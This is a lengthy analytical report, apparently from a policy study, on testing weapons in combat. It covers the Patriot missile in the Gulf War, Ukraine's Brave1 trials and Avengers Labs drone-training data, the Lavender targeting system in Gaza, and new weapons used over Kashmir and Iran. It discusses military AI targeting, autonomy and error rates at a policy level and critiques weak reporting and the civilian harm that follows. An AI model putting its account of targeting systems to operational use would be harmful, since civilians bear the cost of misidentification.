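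A false report of success can leave the army worse off than no trial at all. If the drones had only a 30 per cent chance of working, the army would do best not to buy them, but the false report would lead it to make a purchase that loses 1.2 on average. Even an honest trial should get credit only for what a test range could not have shown more cheaply.

### Prototype warfare

Armies have usually treated the early use of unfinished weapons as an emergency measure, but prototype warfare makes it a policy. Leonhard proposed the idea in 1998, and it attracted little official interest until Kozloski (2017), an analyst for the US Navy, revived it in *The Path to Prototype Warfare*. Kozloski argued that the policy would help surprise an enemy, who would have to prepare for every unfamiliar weapon they might face and would more often prepare for the wrong one. Kozloski also argued that because planners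 predict badly, they should pay to learn about several designs and put off mass production until they know what they need. The Pentagon did this with guided missiles in the late 1940s and could then move quickly to full production when the Korean War raised demand.

The missile example supports building prototypes, but it is much weaker support for taking them to war, because this kind of hedging usually relies on field or fleet exercises. The same is true of the experimental aircraft that Williams and Shaffer (2015), in *The Defense Innovation Initiative*, presented as a model for the Pentagon when budgets were shrinking. The X-1 series, which included the first aircraft to break the sound barrier in level flight, made 236 test flights, none of them in combat, with three major accidents.

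Project Maven, the drone-video project that led to the Maven Smart System, took the idea closer to operations. Its head, the air force general Jack Shanahan, hoped it would lead to the use of AI across the whole Defense Department. He described it as the beginning of prototype warfare, in which units would try out prototypes in real operational settings, where they could "fail early and fail small". Google left the project after more than 4,000 of its employees objected to the company's involvement, but the doctrine of prototype warfare continued to spread.

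The British Army adopted a definition of prototype warfare under which commanders take risks "with a higher than normal tolerance for failure", in the words of an article in War Room, the US Army War College's journal. *Deploying Prototype Warfare*, by the British defence company QinetiQ, defines the concept as a willingness to go on operations with capabilities "not normally considered ready for operational deployment", though with safety measures. The Dutch defence ministry's 2018 innovation strategy favoured small experiments in "field labs" with start-ups and universities, and Hoijtink found that the army's labs often acted without formal permission. In the United States, a special type of contract already allowed the Pentagon to buy prototypes outside most of the usual procurement rules. Hegseth went further in January 2026, the month before the campaign against Iran began, and promised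 "a wartime approach" to people and policies that blocked progress.

Hoijtink's objection, that such a programme can count any result as a success, draws on anthropologists who studied experiments in public health and development. Ordinary medicine requires evidence that a treatment works before it is used, but in the programmes these anthropologists described, the intervention came first and created a need for evidence that it had worked. Calling a project an experiment also helps to deflect complaints. When the Dutch parliament asked about the data centre, which had no legal basis for collecting data on citizens, the minister replied that it was merely experimental. The harm that Hoijtink says falls on people elsewhere is part of H in the inequality.

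Hoijtink's objection goes too far if it applies to all learning from failure. Engineers routinely learn from failures, and bridge-building is still open to criticism. A programme is open to refutation when those running it name in advance a result that would end it. The definitions of prototype warfare quoted here allow for failure but include no such result. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* makes a similar complaint about Hegseth's memo, under which success depends on how fast units adopt AI, not on how reliable it is.

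The defenders of prototype warfare see part of this problem. Kaushal and Louth warn of "mutation without selection", in which experiments pile up and nobody weeds out the bad ones. They cite the French navy of the late nineteenth century, which pursued radical ideas and ended up with what one admiral called "a fleet of experiments". But they blame peacetime tests for being too soft, and they expect conditions closer to real use to expose the weak designs.

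They answer the moral objection by arguing that slow procurement kills people too, although no inquiry will list a missing jammer as the cause of a soldier's death. For example, in the last days of the Gulf War, on 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The local Patriot battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a small error in how its computer handled time had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by the congressional auditors now called the Government Accountability Office, reports that the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after it.

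A quicker repair would probably have saved those soldiers, which is a strong argument for fast updates. It is a weaker argument for skipping tests, because somebody could have found the fault before the war by leaving a battery switched on for four days.

### Combat as an experiment

Armies testing a weapon in combat can rarely take any of the steps that doctors take to test a drug. Doctors give the drug to some patients and not to others, decide beforehand what will count as recovery, and report what happened to every patient.

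The hardest problem is the lack of a control group, because nobody can rerun an attack without the new weapon. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that Scuds did more damage on the ground in Israel after Patriot batteries arrived than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because Iraqi crews might have aimed better in the later weeks, or falling Patriots might have caused some of the damage.

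Often nobody knows what happened to the target, which may be in the sea or behind enemy lines. After Pakistan fired Chinese-made missiles in the 2025 clash over Kashmir, for example, the two sides did not agree on how many aircraft had fallen. The first reports usually come from those who fired. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*, classified Pentagon reports after the Gulf War cut the success rate of the F-117A stealth aircraft from 90 to 60 per cent, and that of the Tomahawk cruise missile from 85 per cent to about half. When early figures repeatedly have to be lowered, the most likely explanation is that people report successes up the chain of command faster than failures.

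Even accurate results from combat go out of date as the enemy adapts. A hit rate measured in March shows how the weapon performed against the jammers in use that month. Pre-war tests also have statistical limits, but a tester can hold the jamming constant and repeat the shot.

### Patriot in the Gulf War

Patriot's use in the Gulf War was the first combat use of a defence against ballistic missiles. By this report's criterion, it was a combat debut but not clearly a trial, because the Army sent Patriot to protect people and did little to learn from it. Crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would cause malfunctions. That was reasonable for a commander under attack, but it meant that the best evidence was never collected.

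A Patriot missile of that period exploded near its target and sprayed metal pellets. It had to be within a few metres of the warhead to have a good chance of destroying it, but the fuse could go off at up to six times that distance and the computer would still record a probable kill. Television audiences and many soldiers saw a flash in the night sky and took it for a hit.

About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews engaged roughly 44 of them. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) recounts how the Army first claimed success against nearly all of those engaged, then lowered the figure in stages to 59 per cent. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and their colleagues were members of a panel that the American Physical Society had set up to examine the dispute.

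GAO examined the evidence for a claimed Patriot success rate of about 70 per cent. One of the two main documents was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep track of events. In several instances, crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The other document was a draft report based on the work of a single engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached the craters days or weeks after impact, often after soldiers had filled them in. The report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. It counted a warhead as destroyed by Patriot if nobody had found damage from it, although some units had never looked. A photograph of a "disabled warhead" actually showed a fuel tank.

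The Army dropped the spreadsheet, gathered more records and produced a new study, in which it said it had high confidence that a quarter of the warheads had been destroyed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed those high-confidence cases and found strong evidence of success, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes, for only about 9 per cent of all engagements. The true success rate could have been higher, because some successes may not have left strong evidence, or lower, if some of the evidence was wrong.

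Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis studied news footage of the engagements in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993). Television cameras record 30 frames a second, and a Scud moves about 70 metres between frames. The footage therefore cannot confirm a hit, which depends on a difference of a few metres, but it can show a wide miss. Because the fireball of an exploding Patriot stays almost still, Lewis and Postol could measure its distance from the Scud and compare that with how far the Scud moved between frames. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the distance was at least about three times that movement. In one engagement over Riyadh it was nine times as large, which suggests a miss of some 630 metres.

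Of 33 attempts, 25 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball overlapped the Scud, but the film then showed the warhead flying on, an explosion on the ground, or both.

| Who judged | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Army, March 1991 | Engaged Scuds that Patriot stopped | 96% |
| Army, May 1991 | The same | 69% |
| Army, April 1992 | Engaged Scuds destroyed, disabled or diverted | 59% |
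| Army, April 1992 | Warhead kills held with high confidence | 25% of engagements |
| GAO, September 1992 | Warhead kills with strong evidence | About 9% of engagements |
| Lewis and Postol, 1993 | Unambiguous warhead kills on film | None in 33 attempts |

The video analysis drew fierce criticism. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, told Congress that television would always show the Patriot exploding behind the Scud, even when the intercept was perfect. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) collected similar views from experts and concluded that the footage was unreliable, though GAO did no technical review of the videos itself. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Zimmerman and two employees of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, argued that the video analysis used criteria for success that virtually guaranteed a finding of failure.

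Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the objections and rejected most of them. The slow frame rate matters when judging near misses by distance, but Lewis and Postol had not tried to do that. The panel also compared the two sets of scores. A success rate of 59 per cent in 44 engagements means 26 successes. Lewis and Postol, who had by then scored up to 29 engagements, counted at least 26 failures. Even if Patriot had succeeded in every other engagement, it would have had no more than 18 successes. The panel did not remeasure the footage, and one member doubted whether the bright object on film was always the warhead. But Israel's wartime defence minister and its chief of staff also said later that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The most reasonable conclusion is that Patriot destroyed very few warheads, though the exact number cannot be recovered.

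Army witnesses told Congress in 1992 that Patriot had been operationally successful even if scientific proof was lacking, and that the data were the best they could get because "it was a war, not a test range". They had a point, and Patriot may have helped in ways that a count of warheads would not capture, for instance by reassuring Israelis and so helping to keep Israel out of the war. But the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* warned that the inflated numbers might lead commanders to station troops behind a defence that could miss almost everything. As in the drone example, the danger came from a false report of success, but here it put lives at risk rather than money.

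Engineers did learn some things quickly from the war. Early on, some Patriots dived into the ground and exploded, at least one in or near Tel Aviv. After 25 January a software change raised the minimum height for an intercept, and Lewis and Postol knew of no further cases. Another change reduced the number of false targets. These faults were obvious, and the engineers could see whether a repair had worked. It was much harder to determine how often Patriot destroyed a warhead, and the Army had left that mainly to Patriot's own programme office, with help from Raytheon.

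Sullivan and colleagues thought it was a mistake to let only those two organisations judge the weapon after the war. They also proposed sending technical staff with new weapons solely to collect data, since crews under fire will never have time to do it. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to settle the dispute by combining the videos with the Army's classified records. The Department of Defense replied that a further review would add little to what it knew.

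## How does Ukraine run trials of AI weapons at the front?

Ukraine requires a unit that tries out a foreign weapon to write a report on it, whereas the American army sent Patriot to the Gulf with no good way of recording how it performed. Brave1 arranges the Ukrainian trials through a scheme called Test in Ukraine. The government set up Brave1 in 2023 with an online hub where Ukrainian arms makers could look for investors and army units could order equipment. When Brave1 opened the scheme in July 2025, its head of investor relations, Artem Moroz, told Reuters that companies would find out "what is really working on the front line". According to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons*, which carried the interview, Ukraine's priorities included air defence, interceptor drones, AI-guided systems and anything that could stop gliding bombs. Moroz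 would not explain how the scheme would operate or what it would cost. The government adopted detailed rules eleven months later.

### One product's route to the front

Occam Industries, a British start-up that makes AI software for drones, is the best-documented foreign participant. It went through the scheme before the June 2026 rules existed, so those rules describe what a similar company would do now.

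The company applies to Brave1. A state body, the Innovation Development Fund, checks who owns the applicant under the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Зміни, що вносяться до постанови Кабінету Міністрів України* (2026), which amends an earlier decree. Makers with a subsidiary in Russia or Belarus, or an owner under sanctions, cannot take part. The rules set no minimum for how much testing the product must already have passed. The product must also comply with Ukraine's export-control law, which covers military goods entering the country as well as leaving it.

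The Fund then finds a military unit, whose commander and higher command must both agree to the trial. The maker lends its product for free and pays for delivery, supplies and the disposal of whatever is left. It must provide full safety and operating instructions and, if necessary, train the soldiers before the trial. Digital State UA explained at the launch that a company can run the tests itself or leave them to Brave1 and wait for a report.

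Occam's software did well in early tests on a proving ground, but the European-made drones that carried it did not suit the front. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, and by May 2026 the software was on Ukrainian drones bound for combat, according to Kohanets in *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*. Nobody has published a hit rate for either version or explained whether the new combination was tested on a range before it was sent to the front. The same software on a drone with a different camera and different handling is in effect a new weapon, so a second round of tests would have been worthwhile.

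After a trial, the unit writes a report that must name the product and its maker, give the dates, describe the technology, state the maker's claimed performance and the trial's results, and recommend how the forces might use the product. But if the trial took place in combat or in an active combat zone, the unit may leave out both the claimed performance and the results. This is understandable, since soldiers under fire have little time for paperwork, but without those two items readers cannot tell from the report whether the weapon performed as its maker claimed.

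The rules also let the maker's specialists record results, fill in the technical parts of the report and assess whether the product matches the maker's claims. The American Physical Society's panel criticised a similar arrangement after the Gulf War, when Raytheon helped to judge its own missile. Copies of the report go to the unit, the military command responsible for innovation, the Fund and the maker, but not to any independent evaluator.

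Many Western firms fall behind on redesign. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, said that Ukrainian makers often update a drone every three months and send it back to the fight. He could name only one Western company ready to work at that speed.

### What happens on a range and what happens in combat

Press accounts blur the difference between testing on ranges and testing in combat at least as much as Ukrainian officials did when discussing Diehl's robot. When the scheme opened, Desmarais's *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* described prototypes going to the battlefield. The 2026 rules allow trials both on ranges and in combat, so readers have to check how each product was tested.

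| Product | On a range | In combat |
|---|---|---|
| Diehl's ground robot | Tried at a brigade's training ground, 2025 | No published trial |
| Occam's drone software | Early tests, followed by a change of drone | On drones bound for combat, May 2026 |
| Airbus technologies | No published trial | Joint front-line testing agreed, July 2026 |
| AI guidance from seven companies | Six passed a common test, September 2026 | Ukraine already uses guidance of this kind |

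Airbus plans to test weapons at the front with Brave1. Their memorandum of understanding, announced on 1 July, provides for "live frontline co-testing", with operational data going straight back to the developers (Airbus, 2026). The company did not name a weapon or a date for the tests. The agreement is Brave1's first strategic partnership with a Western manufacturer.

*Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* (Kohanets, 2025) reported that Brave1 had received 45 applications by August 2025. By May 2026, hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were running tests, some of them on the battlefield, according to Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk. He did not say how many companies had reached the battlefield or how many products had failed.

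Ukraine's clearest battlefield trials come under separate rules, which cover both Ukrainian and foreign products. Since April 2026 the defence ministry has been able to buy a small number of new weapons, including ones the forces have not yet formally registered, and give them to chosen units for what the law calls experimental combat use. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters, describes the procedure. Officials consider earlier test results and decide how many weapons the trial needs. Afterwards a report compares the weapon with its declared characteristics and assesses whether it solved the troops' problem. The unit may attach video, log files and intercepted radio traffic as evidence. Such a report would be far more useful than the one foreign makers may get from a combat trial under Test in Ukraine.

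Officials regulated these trials because new products had been reaching combat units in an "unsystematic and uncontrolled" way, with no legal procedure to govern them, according to *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026), a notice from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP). Battlefield trials were already happening without rules, so the new rules probably made them more orderly.

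Range tests have become more systematic too. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a common test in September 2026 of drones with automatic guidance from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving light armoured vehicle, lock on to it from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Products passed if they scored two hits in three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended all of them for purchase.

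With only three attempts, a drone that hits its target half the time would pass this test half the time. The published scenario mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles. The test measured whether a drone could hit its assigned vehicle, but didn't measure whether it could distinguish that vehicle from a civilian one, such as a tractor.

### How combat footage trains a model

In March 2026 Ukraine opened its combat data to allied governments and to companies that want to train AI for drones. In *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, a film for the German broadcaster DW, Ritters (2026) reported that the collection held more than two million hours of drone footage and grew by over five terabytes a day. The legal rules forbid the direct access that Ritters described. Asters explains that companies can train and test their models on the ministry's systems but cannot extract or copy the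 footage.

A model learns very little from unlabelled footage, so people first go through selected frames, draw a box around each object and name it. During training, the model receives a frame without these labels and predicts what is in it and where. An algorithm measures how far the predictions are from the labels and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the training frames. Developers hold back some labelled frames to test the model on pictures it has not seen.

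The usable collection is much smaller than the archive because labelling is slow. Avengers Labs, the ministry's main training platform, has about five million labelled frames, which would last less than two days at thirty frames a second. These frames still provide the wartime images that such software needs, and the ministry keeps adding new ones.

The collection has a bias that would be hard to avoid, because drone crews film what they are looking for. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists the collection's contents as tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and enemy drones, with no mention of tractors, ambulances or villagers. A model needs many examples of what it must not attack, and it is not publicly known how many the platform contains. A good score on frames from Ukrainian fields would also be weak evidence of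 how a British company's model would perform in a desert or a large city.

The ministry says its detection system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 per cent is the only performance figure it has published, and it doesn't account for false alarms. If the cameras film 100 military vehicles and 900 civilian ones, the system finds 70 of the military vehicles. If it also mistakes one civilian vehicle in twenty for a military one, it raises 45 false alarms, and about two in five of its alerts are wrong. This may be tolerable if a person checks each alert, but a drone that attacked whatever it detected would attack those 45 civilian vehicles.

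More than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on Avengers Labs, and three of the resulting products are already used on the battlefield, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir and focuses on intercepting drones. Britain became the first foreign state with access to Avengers Labs under an agreement of August 2026. Livingstone reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) that up to a dozen British firms would take part, and that Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The firms' first task is to make drones work when radio links or satellite navigation fail.

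Collecting footage is not in itself a battlefield trial, because the crews would fly those missions anyway. A company comes much closer to running a trial when it puts a model on drones at the front, gathers the new footage and sends back an improved version.

### How much the drones decide

Ukraine's defence ministry describes two common uses of models trained on Avengers data. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last stage of the flight. In the other, an unmanned system goes to a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

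The first is not an autonomous weapon system as defined here, because a person has selected the target. It mainly solves a problem with jamming, which tends to cut the link between pilot and drone just when the pilot needs it most. The second could well be one, depending on whether its mission logic requires a person's approval before the drone attacks, which the ministry has not published. The ministry's assurance that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike" could be true either way, because someone who sends a drone into an area to attack any tank it finds has also made a decision, much like someone who launches a Harpy against any radar.

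Ukraine's Ministry of Defence is more open about autonomy in interceptors. Its *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* calls for systems that independently detect, identify and destroy aerial targets, on the grounds that Russia attacks with too many drones at once. A mistake about an aerial target is less likely to kill someone than a mistake about a vehicle, since most aerial targets have nobody on board. However, wreckage still falls on people, and a wrongly identified aircraft might have a crew.

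Most of the publicly described systems that attack ground targets leave the choice of target to a person, though some may not, and the trend is towards more autonomy. Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the number of successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but it did not give the starting number. The ministry wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front, according to its *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukraine's work with Britain will include swarms of drones that find threats and targets for themselves.

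Much less is public about Russia, and a good deal of what is known comes from Ukrainians who study the wreckage. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and choose targets. Outsiders do not know how the V2U was tested before it was used, or how often it picks the wrong target. Russia's defence ministry set up a centre called Rubikon in 2024 that fights with drones and develops new ways of using them, so the centre very probably runs battlefield trials routinely. Russia has also repeatedly modified the Iranian-designed Shahed drone since it began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in 2022.

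### Rules on safety, law and failure

The Test in Ukraine rules give some protection to the soldiers who try out a weapon, through safety instructions, training and approval from higher command. But they also exempt every trial under the scheme from Ukraine's ordinary weapons-testing procedure, which dates from 2021.

The published rules also do not require a legal review of the weapon before a unit uses it. They do not limit where a trial may take place or how close civilians may be, or specify any result that would stop a trial. They do not require anyone to report an accident, a strike on the wrong target or harm to a civilian, or make anyone liable to a soldier or bystander whom the weapon injures. The responsibilities they do assign concern property, such as who looks after the maker's equipment and who clears away its remains. Similarly, the data scheme makes companies liable for breaking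 the terms of access.

Other law may fill some of these gaps. IHL binds Ukrainian commanders in a trial as in any other attack, and Ukraine's duty to review new weapons also applies. The armed forces may also have secret orders on accidents, since most armies keep some safety procedures secret. But outsiders, including a family whose house a test drone has hit, cannot check any of this.

### Who gains and who carries the risk

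Ukraine defends its trials first by pointing out that it is fighting an invasion. Its soldiers will be in combat with whatever they have, so keeping an unfinished interceptor on the test range does not keep them, or people in the cities, out of danger. Ukrinform's *Ukraine eases procurement rules for testing innovative weapons in combat* reports that, when the government allowed purchases for combat trials, Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said the aim was to stop inventions from going out of date while officials processed them. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then defence minister, argued in the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world* that Ukraine must beat Russia "in every technological cycle", and that sharing data with partners brings better systems to the front sooner.

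This case is stronger than Germany's at Ypres or Russia's in Syria. In the earlier inequality, G is large. Much of the harm in H, which a distant power could ignore, falls on Ukraine's own citizens, so their government has reason to count it. The government also consented to the trials on its own territory, which Belgium's government never did at Ypres.

The number of lives the trials save is unknown. They plausibly save some, since a drone that can finish its attack despite jamming may stop a vehicle that would otherwise reach a Ukrainian trench. But the tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes does not show how many of those strikes a pilot would have completed without AI, or how much of the improvement came from combat trials rather than tests on the range.

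Critics of wartime testing object that outside companies benefit while soldiers and civilians bear the risk. The companies do gain a great deal. Hrytseniuk has said that the process lets them call their products tested and, in some cases, combat-proven, according to OBOZ.UA's *Страна номер один*. The US International Trade Administration's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*, a guide for exporters, calls Ukraine "a unique opportunity to battle-test weapons". Some of the benefits have little to do with Ukraine's survival. One pilot project under the British agreement uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* lists protecting military bases "from protestors" as one of the project's uses.

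Companies lend the equipment, train the soldiers and may lose the product, but they do not have to put their own people in danger. Under the Test in Ukraine rules, the maker's representatives attend a trial only if they agree to. The rules require the commander's agreement for the unit, but they do not require agreement from its soldiers, many of whom are conscripts, or from people who live nearby. A government's consent can make a trial lawful under its own rules even if none of these people have accepted the risk. That consent also means less to Ukrainians under Russian occupation, who may live beside the targets and cannot complain to Kyiv.

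Ukraine's argument is therefore strongest for weapons that its troops have asked for and would keep. It is weaker for a product that the forces do not need and whose maker mainly wants a recommendation to show other buyers. Brave1's priority list should keep out some of these products, but the rules do not require a foreign product to be on it. The need for speed is a good reason to shorten a test, but it does not explain why a combat report may omit the results. A commander could note a misfire or a wrong target in a few minutes, and the next unit to receive the same drone would know what to watch for.

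## What happened when new systems were first used in Gaza, Kashmir and Iran?

Ukraine's rules allow a unit to leave the results of a combat trial out of its report. In Gaza, by contrast, the Israeli army reportedly knew that a new targeting program was wrong about one time in ten, and approved sweeping use of it anyway. The first combat uses of new systems in Gaza, Kashmir and Iran therefore raise the questions of what the users knew beforehand and whether knowing more would have changed what they did.

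### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is software that Israeli military intelligence uses to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham (2024) revealed it in *‘Lavender’*, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain how it works in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research. Israel holds phone locations, payment records, drone footage and details of family ties for people throughout Gaza. Lavender learns patterns typical of known militants and gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one. Someone then sets a threshold, and everybody above it becomes a possible target. Lowering the threshold lengthens the list and usually adds more mistakes.

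The program learns from data on confirmed militants and on many people whose status is unconfirmed, a method called positive-unlabelled learning. It does not need examples of confirmed civilians, so a paramedic who often phones the same people as a militant could score high.

According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 was still adjusting Lavender in the first few weeks of the war. The unit then cross-checked a random sample of the program's predictions and concluded that 90 per cent were right. Based on that result, the army approved sweeping use. Lavender's first weeks therefore come close to a battlefield trial.

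Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, according to Abraham's sources. If one in ten was marked by mistake, that is about 3,700 people, but the real number could be quite different. If the unit had sampled 300 names, for example, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The check could also repeat any errors in the intelligence it relied on, and its result applied only to the threshold in force at the time.

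Officers did not have to examine why Lavender had chosen someone. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army usually bombed these men at home at night, with their families present, because they were easier to find there. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked them until they arrived. A strike could kill everyone in a man's house even if Lavender was right about him, and an error rate for names does not count those relatives.

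The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it is "completely false" that such tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. Its statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the military may attack. The IDF says nobody may rely on the database alone and that an analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to strike, according to the statement, after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

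Much of the IDF's statement can be true alongside the officers' accounts, since it describes what IDF procedures require and the officers described what they did in the first weeks. The statement gives no error rate and doesn't mention the sample check or the 20 seconds. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analyst thought the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but warned that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

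Soldiers have since given more testimony about the army's targeting methods in *Naza*, a documentary that Abraham made with Rachel Szor and that won a special jury prize at Venice in September 2026. The title is the army's abbreviation for collateral damage. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

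Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap, and that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without it. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept because, in the same account, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that aim might have bombed as heavily from a shorter list of targets. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 72,000 dead by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accepted about 70,000, but neither figure shows how many died in strikes that began with Lavender, so the death toll doesn't settle the matter either.

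Better testing would probably have prevented only a small part of this harm. A larger sample would have given a more precise error rate, but the army already had a rough estimate and accepted it. Longer checks on each name, and a rule against bombing low-ranking suspects in their homes, would have saved many more people.

### Chinese weapons over Kashmir

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after an attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir killed 26 civilians. Pakistan bought about 82 per cent of its imported arms from China between 2019 and 2023, so it fought largely with Chinese equipment. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025), written for Congress, lists the J-10 fighter, the PL-15 air-to-air missile and the HQ-9 air-defence system among the modern Chinese weapons used in combat for the first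 time. The commission called their use a "real-world field experiment" and thought Beijing had used the conflict to test and advertise them.

The Indian army went further, saying that China had given Pakistan live information on Indian positions and had used the conflict as a testing ground. Pakistan denied this, and China neither confirmed nor denied how far it was involved. China's foreign ministry later dismissed the commission's report as biased. Shaikh, a Pakistani commentator, argued that the commission had exaggerated China's role to play down Pakistan's victory, and that nobody can credit a country's battlefield strategy to its arms supplier.

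Shaikh has a point about who decided to use the weapons. Pakistan fired weapons it owned at an enemy that was attacking it, and there is no good public evidence that it chose any of them to learn something, so by the criterion used here this was a combat debut. China may well have learned a great deal from it, but a supplier can do that without having arranged for its weapons to be used. The commission itself said that "proxy war" might overstate China's role.

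The advertising is better documented than the experiment. In its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025), the commission says that China took part in a disinformation campaign against the French Rafale, a rival to the J-10, which passed off video-game clips as combat footage. Chinese diplomats reportedly failed to talk Indonesia out of buying Rafales. But in October 2025 Indonesia confirmed an order for 42 J-10s, after its defence ministry had said that it would take reports from the Kashmir fighting into account. Some of those reports may have come from the campaign. (The commission's first version had contained errors about the Indonesian purchase, among other things.)

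The dispute over these weapons is about how many aircraft they shot down, not about a malfunction that killed civilians, so there is no known harm that more testing would have prevented. Independent test results would have been more useful to a buyer such as Indonesia than either side's account of the battle.

### An American copy of an Iranian drone

The Pentagon unveiled LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, in July 2025. US forces used it against Iran at the start of the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Each drone costs about $35,000, which is cheap for a weapon that can fly hundreds of kilometres.

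Eight months is shorter than usual for American weapons testing. LUCAS copies a design that Russia had already fired by the thousand at Ukraine, which reduced the uncertainty about whether it would fly, but did less to show that its American navigation and software would work. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, proudly announced the first use of LUCAS but did not publish a hit rate or a list of targets. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether LUCAS harmed civilians or whether longer testing would have prevented any harm.

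### The Precision Strike Missile at Lamerd

Much more is known about another American weapon first used on the same day, the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), a ballistic missile that the US Army fires from a truck. It can fly at least 499 kilometres, just short of the range that a treaty prohibited until 2019. It explodes in the air above its target and throws tungsten pellets in all directions to kill troops and destroy unarmoured vehicles.

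The Army had completed this missile's initial operational test in New Mexico on 26 September 2025, according to Ames (2025), writing for the Army. Crews fired four missiles at a mock staging area 200 kilometres away, and the missiles met every objective for accuracy and height of burst.

Four shots is a small test, though the Army had fired others earlier. A missile that failed one time in four would still get through four shots without a failure about a third of the time. In *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*, DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent tester, asked the Army to pay for additional missiles, to finish reliability testing "with statistical confidence", and to fire some shots under GPS jamming. It had already asked for the jamming shots a year before. DOT&E classified its findings on how well the missile worked.

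At about 5 p.m. on 28 February, missiles exploded over Lamerd, a town of some 30,000 people in southern Iran. One exploded above a sports hall where girls were practising volleyball, next to a school and a Revolutionary Guards compound. Others hit residential areas nearby. *More civilian casualties come to light from a strike* (Jaafari, 2026) reports that a ten-year-old player, Helma, ran to her coach saying something was burning in her chest. She had only a small wound, but a few minutes later she fainted and never woke up.

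Thomas, Jalali and Sardarizadeh (2026), of the BBC's verification team, showed security-camera footage of one strike to three analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes and one at McKenzie Intelligence. All four thought the weapon was probably a PrSM, judging by its shape and length and the size of the blast. Two days later The New York Times (2026) reached the same conclusion from video and the pattern of small holes in the walls, and an American official confirmed it anonymously.

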